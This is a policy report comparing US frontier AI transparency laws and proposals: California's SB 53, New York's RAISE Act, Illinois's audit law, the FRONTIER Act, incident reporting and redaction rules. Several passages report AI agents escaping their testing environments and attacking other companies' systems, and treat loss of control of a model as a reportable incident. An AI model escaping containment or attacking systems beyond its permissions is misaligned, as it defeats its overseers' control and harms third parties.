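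A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only developers' reports. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must give the governor and the legislature a yearly summary that names no companies.

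The definition excludes many of the incidents that have alarmed people most. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments in 2026 and attacked other companies' systems, and it notes that SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. Such an attack is reportable only if it injures someone, does catastrophic damage or involves the sort of deception described above, and most would probably not qualify.

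That September, Newsom asked state agencies to recommend adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents". In November, his panel of experts proposed that developers report more kinds of incidents, and critical ones within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### False statements and the staff who might expose them

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it seems to cover blog posts and executives' interviews.

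A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed its model was safe, but relied on a test that its engineers knew had malfunctioned, would probably meet the first condition but not the second.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a published test result is accurate, so this ban relies heavily on employees to report violations. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on what it is doing about their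 report.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the disclosure contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The new protections don't cover an engineer whose work is unrelated to these incidents, although California's older whistleblower law still applies. CalMatters reported that the governor's panel had recommended extending the protections to contractors and former employees.

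### From the California Report to SB 53

The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar led the work and published the final version in June 2025. The report bases its principles on empirical research, historical analysis, and modelling and simulations.

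Under SB 53, the state trusts each company to write its own rules, on the ground that companies know most about their models. It verifies what they do through publication, incident reports, protected whistleblowers and the attorney general. The law addresses most of the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues had found in public information. The framework and the transparency report cover safety practices and testing before release, and incident reports cover some of the effects afterwards. SB 53 leaves out training data because another California law, AB 2013, covers it.

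The legislature gave a similar reason for acting. It found in SB 53 that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) accordingly describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The California State Assembly called it "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom's signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented the law as a model of "well-balanced AI policies" for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

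### The dispute over mandatory audits

The most important requirement legislators removed was the independent audit. SB 1047 had a section on third-party audits that SB 53, as passed, lacks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Without an audit, no independent expert has a legal right to see the evidence behind a company's published summaries.

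The request to drop audits from SB 53 most likely came from the industry. Legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, and OpenAI and similar companies were among its critics. Legislators made several changes at once, so this is an inference from who opposed the bill.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after objections from the technology industry but signed the narrower SB 53, which two other states have since copied. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it focused on transparency, still favoured innovation and would make a good national standard. He also predicted that audits could return under California's next governor.

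Critics say SB 53 lost its means of verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law falls far short of the protection the public needs from catastrophic risks, and opposes making it the federal standard. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argued in September 2026 that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (quoted in CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

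Newsom signed two laws that month, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI for compliance with California law to register with the state from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Developers may still want an audit because it can reduce their legal liability for harm.

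These laws support the argument that audits should have been left out in 2025 because California had no rules on who was fit to carry them out. An audit by a firm that was unqualified or friendly to the developer could give false reassurance. But this only justifies delaying audits, which legislators could have done by setting a later start date, as Illinois did.

Choosing and paying the auditor is a harder problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want repeat work, CalMatters reported. The governor's panel suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies and license them, so that the state could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence.

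Newsom has since changed his position on the main question, whether to require independent audits. In November 2026, just over a year after signing SB 53 without such a requirement, he recommended mandatory independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also proposes that the state set baseline standards, which would address the problem of vague frameworks. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, urged the governor and the legislature to enact the proposals. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

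### How New York and Illinois differ

The original version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to adopt safety protocols before release, give them to the authorities and review them every year, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The public would have seen a redacted protocol, while the attorney general could have read the full one, according to MultiState. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she wrote that the draft "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments she had negotiated were signed on 27 March 2026 and replaced the text with a less demanding one modelled on SB 53.

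Illinois also started from California's wording but added the audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit the crucial part of the law because it requires companies to have an outsider confirm that they meet their own standards. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty.

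The table compares the California statute with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects; since 1 January 2026 | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten; from 1 January 2027 | As in California; from 1 January 2028 |
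| Changes to the framework | Publish with reasons within 30 days | The same | The same |
| Transparency report | Before or at deployment; since 1 January 2026 | Same contents and deadline; from 1 January 2027 | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; from 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
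| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general |

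The California and New York frameworks cover the same subjects, but only New York requires the description to be detailed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two frameworks as identical, but a regulator could use New York's requirement to reject a vague framework. New York's new office can also make rules and demand further reports or publications, so the state could in time require considerably more than California without passing another law.

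Of the duties that all three states impose on developers, incident reporting has the most varied deadlines. If a company learns of a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it must report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March and to California by 16 March. The three states define these incidents in the same way, so the simplest course is to report to all three by the Thursday deadline. A company can also use one framework for all three states if it is detailed enough for New York, and one transparency report if it includes machine-readable summaries for Illinois.

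The Illinois audit requirement is harder to satisfy. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and become subject to the audit requirement on 1 April. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and may read the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company can insist that the auditor work on company premises and take no copies.

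The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public audit may not appear until late 2028 or later.

Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the soft pressure that Saurous described remains. The audit tests whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether that framework is good enough. It should catch a developer that skipped outside testing it had promised, but a developer that never promised any could pass.

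The three laws also differ in how far a federal rule could replace them. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. In Illinois, a designated federal rule could replace the whole state law, but only if it also required independent audits. A federal transparency law without audits would therefore leave Illinois's audit requirement in place, unless Congress expressly overrode it.

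### What California still has to settle

SB 53 leaves many practical questions to the officials who carry it out. On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to these questions, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by Marta Ziosi, lead writer Scott Singer and 11 others. Singer and Cuéllar both worked on the California Report, so some of the guide's advice comes from people who helped design the approach. Michael Chen, another of the writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates. The guide is not an outside assessment of SB 53, but its writers have good reason to want the law to work.

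Ziosi et al. single out three choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a safety framework should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year, so the state has a procedure for reconsidering coverage, but it has none for deciding how detailed a framework should be. New York's law gives an agency general power to make rules for frameworks, and SB 53 does not. California officials could publish guidance, but a company could ignore it. The attorney general could sue over a framework that barely mentions a required subject and let a judge decide whether it complies, but that would take time and settle only the points in that case. California may end up relying on New York's rules, since a developer that writes a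 detailed framework for one state has little reason to write a vaguer one for the other.

The Office of Emergency Services will have to sort incident reports. The statute requires it to review the reports developers send and lets it pass them on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but doesn't specify which reports are urgent or what the office should do about them. If legislators widen the definition of an incident, the office will also have to separate minor failures from early signs of something serious.

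Ziosi et al. call SB 53 a critical first step and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The law's main source of information about that last danger is the confidential summary on internal use, which the state may receive only once every three months. If AI systems begin to design their successors quickly, a company could replace a model before the state receives the summary describing it.

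## Proposed rules that were rejected, withdrawn or are still pending

Before any state required developers to publish safety information, the federal government briefly required them to report it to officials. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training activities and the security around them, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of its red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

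The order called for this information "on an ongoing basis" but set no timetable. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it every quarter of any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule would not have made the notifications, questions or answers public.

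President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. He could end the requirement on his own because it rested on a previous president's order. The reports would have reached officials earlier than anything a developer must now submit to California, since a company would have reported a model while still planning to train it.

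The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in December 2023 by Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to decide what developers of widely used models must report to it and what they must publish, including where their training data came from. Because the bill left the details to the commission, it is hard to say how much a report would have contained. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

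### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and let the attorney general see the full text. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first use or release, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

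Most of the opposition was to other parts of the bill. Developers would have been liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). They would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely, which worried people who release open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Cloud companies would have had to monitor customers who trained AI models, and critics saw this as surveillance that could also expose business information to competitors.

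Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it would therefore have applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. Wiener replied that the veto left companies that were building an extremely powerful technology free of binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments cannot be enforced.

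Newsom's complaint is more convincing about liability and shutdown than about publication, because a company loses little by publishing a protocol for a model that turns out to be harmless. SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, kept the publication requirement but dropped the liability and shutdown provisions. CSIS found no shutdown duty in any of the newer state bills it compared. In Washington, however, mandatory "kill switches" are now among the measures gaining support in both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

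### Bills in Michigan and Utah

In June 2025 Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative, introduced Michigan's HB 4668. The bill would require a developer to publish a safety and security protocol and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed both the protocol and the law. It would protect whistleblowers but would not require developers to report incidents.

The Michigan bill would apply to large developers, defined as companies that have spent at least $100 million on training models, including at least $5 million on a single model. Using fewer computing operations in training would not exempt a company that met these thresholds, although it can under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. CSIS reported in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to approval, and the bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first.

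Utah's HB 286 failed after the White House intervened. It would have required developers with models above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety plan. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to be used by minors would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Safety incidents would have had to be reported to a state office within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, has since won a Senate seat and, as Keith reports, plans to bring it back next session.

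### Anthropic's framework of July 2025

Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework, published on 7 July 2025, proposed rules covering only developers with roughly $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment. Each developer would publish a standing account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, both from weapons and from models that act against their developers' intentions. It would also publish a system card for each model at release, summarising the tests, their results and the safeguards. A company could redact trade secrets and anything dangerous to publish, but lying about its compliance would be illegal.

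Anthropic argued that its main rivals already published similar documents, and that a law would stop them from withdrawing the documents as models became more powerful. It also wanted the law not to prescribe particular tests, because testing methods soon go out of date. Both arguments are reasonable, and they suited Anthropic, which already wrote system cards and would have had to change very little.

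CSIS rated the proposal and the Seoul commitments as the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared. The proposal required no audit, so readers would have depended on whistleblowers or an investigation to expose a false report. Other critics suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that would hold back its competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit.

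The usual version of this charge, that only large companies can absorb the cost of compliance, has little force against Anthropic's framework, because its thresholds exempted small companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* made that argument about OpenAI in 2026, writing that a smaller company "has to build a department" to do what a large one does already. CCIA, a technology trade group, made the opposite complaint about state laws in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), objecting that they focus on large developers and overlook risky models from small ones.

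A better criticism is that the framework would have made the leading companies' existing practices the legal standard. That would not have hurt small competitors, but it would have made it easier for those companies to argue that they were already doing enough.

### The moratorium and the order against state laws

While states were writing these bills, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. Their 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which negotiators later shortened to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium would have blocked state disclosure laws without creating a federal one. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a second attempt that November, which also failed.

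President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created the task force that sues states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It did not itself require developers to disclose anything, but in it Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

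An order of this kind directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's statute. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made this point within days. EPIC makes the same objection to the FTC's draft statement of July 2026, which holds that federal rules implicitly displace state AI laws that conflict with them. As of late November 2026, no court had ruled on the question. A developer that releases a frontier model today therefore still has to publish the report that California requires.

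The order has worked better as a threat. Colorado's AI Act, which regulates the use of AI in important decisions about people, faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department in 2026, and the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. The White House's letter to Utah had a similar effect without a lawsuit. Elsewhere the threat has mostly failed. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

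### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It was the first serious federal proposal to offer something in return for pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Its disclosure duties closely followed those of the states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would have required large developers to publish a safety framework. It would also have required a transparency report before or at each release, and incident reports within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.

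The draft's verification requirements went beyond those of the states. Every six months, large developers would have had to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to check whether they complied with the law and whether their safeguards were adequate. Illinois's audit covers only compliance, and the state does not require auditors to be licensed.

In exchange, states could not have regulated the development of AI models for three years. This would have removed the three frontier laws and, according to Trahan's office, AB 2013, the California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft's transparency report did not cover training data, so the public would have lost that information.

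The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use the freeze in court to get other state laws struck down. Some in the industry disliked the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful overall as written because its pre-emption was so broad.

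Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft, except for its safety rules, into 11 bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### The FRONTIER Act

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026. Like the state laws, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it sorts developers by both revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A company with modest sales can therefore count as large if it spends heavily on AI, which is not the case under the state laws.

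| Duty | Who would owe it | Who would read the result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | Public | Before or at deployment |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Within 72 hours |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Public | Within a year of the law's enactment |
| Audit of whether the developer followed its framework | Large developers | Public, with redactions | Every year |
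| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Very large developers | Commerce Department | At least every six months |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than California's law on several points. A smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its transparency report could be fined up to $1 million a day. The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so developers would probably have had to report some of the 2026 cases in which AI agents attacked other companies' systems. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California has no power to do.

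The bill's ban on false statements is weaker than California's because it covers only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. An executive could therefore mislead the public in an interview without breaking it.

The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Congress would therefore have to vote again to extend the law to capable models that need less compute.

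The bill's most serious flaw may be its timing. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, though a state could argue that an obligation already in force isn't new. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and those laws immediately stopped applying, large developers would not need a safety framework under federal law until 1 March 2028. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements are ready.

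Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November 2026 her office released an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones, an arrangement called floor pre-emption. The full text had not been published by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models, and Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. The current bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027, so Trahan will need to introduce the new version in the next Congress.

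### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from Congress

In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to pre-empt state AI laws. On 2 June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law that would first copy the three states' frontier laws, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, developers would publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, and Congress would then pre-empt state laws on frontier safety.

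The blueprint would also have CAISI evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish the evaluation by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI says it wants states to pass similar laws until Congress acts, creating a national standard in practice. This somewhat weakens its own case for pre-emption, because a federal law that overrides state laws saves companies much less if those laws already match closely.

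Anthropic has moved away from the light rules it proposed in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now considers transparency insufficient and cites the company's Mythos model as evidence that frontier models pose real risks to infrastructure and national security, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to an agency that can act on the results. The proposal sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in the state laws, and applies to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). It could therefore cover many capable models that the state laws miss.

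At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model before training, internal use and release. They would have to disclose serious incidents publicly but could share sensitive material only with regulators and independent evaluators. The government could block training or release. This summary comes from HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan. It warns that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The objection has some merit, since the plan depends on outsiders the public can trust. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in the FRONTIER Act would partly address it.

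Amodei also opposes broad pre-emption and regards the principles as a minimum, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The principles are not yet a bill, and they met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

### Whether one national rule should replace state laws

Companies release the same model in every state, and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. It therefore makes sense for one national agency, with access to intelligence and security experts, to read the reports and set the standard. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal law would also give residents of every state the same protection and developers one set of deadlines and one regulator. Republicans and the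 industry may accept a federal duty only if it pre-empts state laws.

The cost argument for pre-emption is weaker than its supporters suggest. The trade group CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it assumes would follow. CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those bills cover every use of AI, and very few regulate frontier developers. The three frontier laws are so similar that complying with all of them adds little paperwork. Differing rules probably do burden small businesses that sell chatbots in many states, but that is a reason to harmonise chatbot rules.

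The plainest argument against pre-emption is that without the state laws, no American law would require a developer to publish a safety framework or its test results when it releases a frontier model. The public would again depend on voluntary promises, which most companies have kept only in part. State laws can also change faster. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI", and California's governor proposed major changes to SB 53 within its first year in force.

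This argument succeeds against the moratorium and the executive order, which would have removed state duties without replacing them. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace most of what the three states require and add a test of whether safeguards are adequate. The Act would still leave a gap before the federal duties begin and take away the states' power to go further. Congress could close the gap by delaying pre-emption, and Trahan's floor would preserve the states' power. Butler favours something similar, a federal law that matches the strongest state protections.

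A federal floor is difficult to apply because someone must decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. A state might require incident reports within 48 hours but define incidents more narrowly than the federal law does. Companies would also still have to follow each stricter state law, so they would lose much of the uniformity they wanted from pre-emption.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many at today's level of concern. At the debate on 1 December 2026, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers,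 CCIA's president, expected some movement but doubted that any law would be comprehensive.

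## Deciding what may be left out of a published report

Most of these transparency laws let developers withhold details that would help a rival or a terrorist more than they would help the public. A developer can also use these exceptions to hide a test that went badly.

### What SB 53 lets a developer cut

Under California's SB 53, a developer may redact a published document only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary omits public safety, the ground a developer would most naturally cite for redacting details of a weapons test. The examples below do not come from the statute.

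| Ground | What a developer could reasonably cut | What it could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A training technique that rivals could copy | Whether it tested the model after using the technique |
| Cybersecurity | The layout of the systems that guard the model weights | The kind of attacker it expects those systems to stop |
| Public safety | Questions and answers from a weapons test | The method, the number of questions and the score |
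| National security | Classified findings from a government tester | That the test took place, and which risk it covered |

The developer must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the cut. A note such as "we removed 40 test questions because the answers could help someone make a weapon" should be enough, but the word "confidential" alone should not. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

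California law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). A poor safety score probably doesn't qualify, because hiding it mainly saves the company embarrassment and the score gives rivals nothing to copy.

A developer may rarely need to redact its transparency report, because SB 53 requires only summaries of its risk assessments. A developer that writes a short summary has arguably redacted nothing and so doesn't have to explain what it left out. The redaction rule matters more for the safety framework, which the developer must publish in full. In both documents, the ban on misleading statements limits what a developer can omit. For example, a developer that reported the biology tests its model passed but left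 out the one it failed would probably break the law. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns developers that redacting too much may make their disclosures less effective.

California officials don't automatically receive the unredacted documents, so the attorney general would have to seek them in an investigation. Before sharing a developer's incident report with the legislature or another agency, officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

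### Confidentiality at the AI Office

The EU protects secrets mainly by limiting who can read them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. Articles 53 and 55 apply this rule to the documents that providers of general-purpose models hand over.

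The AI Office sees trade secrets that a developer may cut from the public summary of its Model Report, so it can check whether the summary leaves out something important. California officials who have only the redacted document cannot make that check.

### Hazardous detail in chemical and biological tests

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. To judge the test, a reader would want to know what the questions covered, which answers counted as correct and where the model failed. But the questions may reveal which steps experts find hardest, and a novice could use the marked answers to learn which suggestions to trust. Even if each fact is already public, a collection that experts have checked can save an attacker a lot of work.

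The usual remedy is to publish the method and the score but not the questions. This still gives readers a good deal to work with. Suppose a model answers 62% of 100 questions correctly, and experts average 55%. The margin of error on the model's score is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 percentage points either way, so the test doesn't show that the model outperforms experts. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 3 points and the same score would be much more worrying. The number of questions and the experts' average are of no use to an attacker. Nor is it dangerous to disclose whether the developer switched off the safeguards for the test, or how often the model refused to answer. STREAM, a reporting standard for these tests, sets out what such a report should contain.

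Developers can also test related skills on harmless materials and publish more of that test, or include a few harmless sample questions. But readers then have to trust that the harmless version is as difficult as the real task.

A third option is to give the full details only to a government tester, which can then state publicly whether the test was sound. The random samples in the EU's Model Report serve a similar purpose. Relying on a government tester works only if it has the expertise and is willing to criticise the developer.

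Another reason for developers to keep test questions private is that if a later model learns the answers from the internet, its score no longer measures its ability. This is a good reason to withhold the questions, even on harmless subjects, but not to withhold the result.

### California's training data law, AB 2013

California's AB 2013 is the best test so far of the legal objections to publication. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It has no compute or revenue threshold and covers systems released since 2022, except some security, aviation and defence systems.

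The summary must address 12 topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the court's order. Developers must describe the datasets' sources or owners, how the data serve the system's purpose, and the number and types of data points. They must disclose whether the data include copyrighted or other protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether they used synthetic data. They must also describe how they cleaned the data and when they collected and first used them.

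*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) judged that the first disclosures from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. OpenAI posted a short document listing broad categories such as public data, data from partners and data from users. Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, though it admitted that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic.

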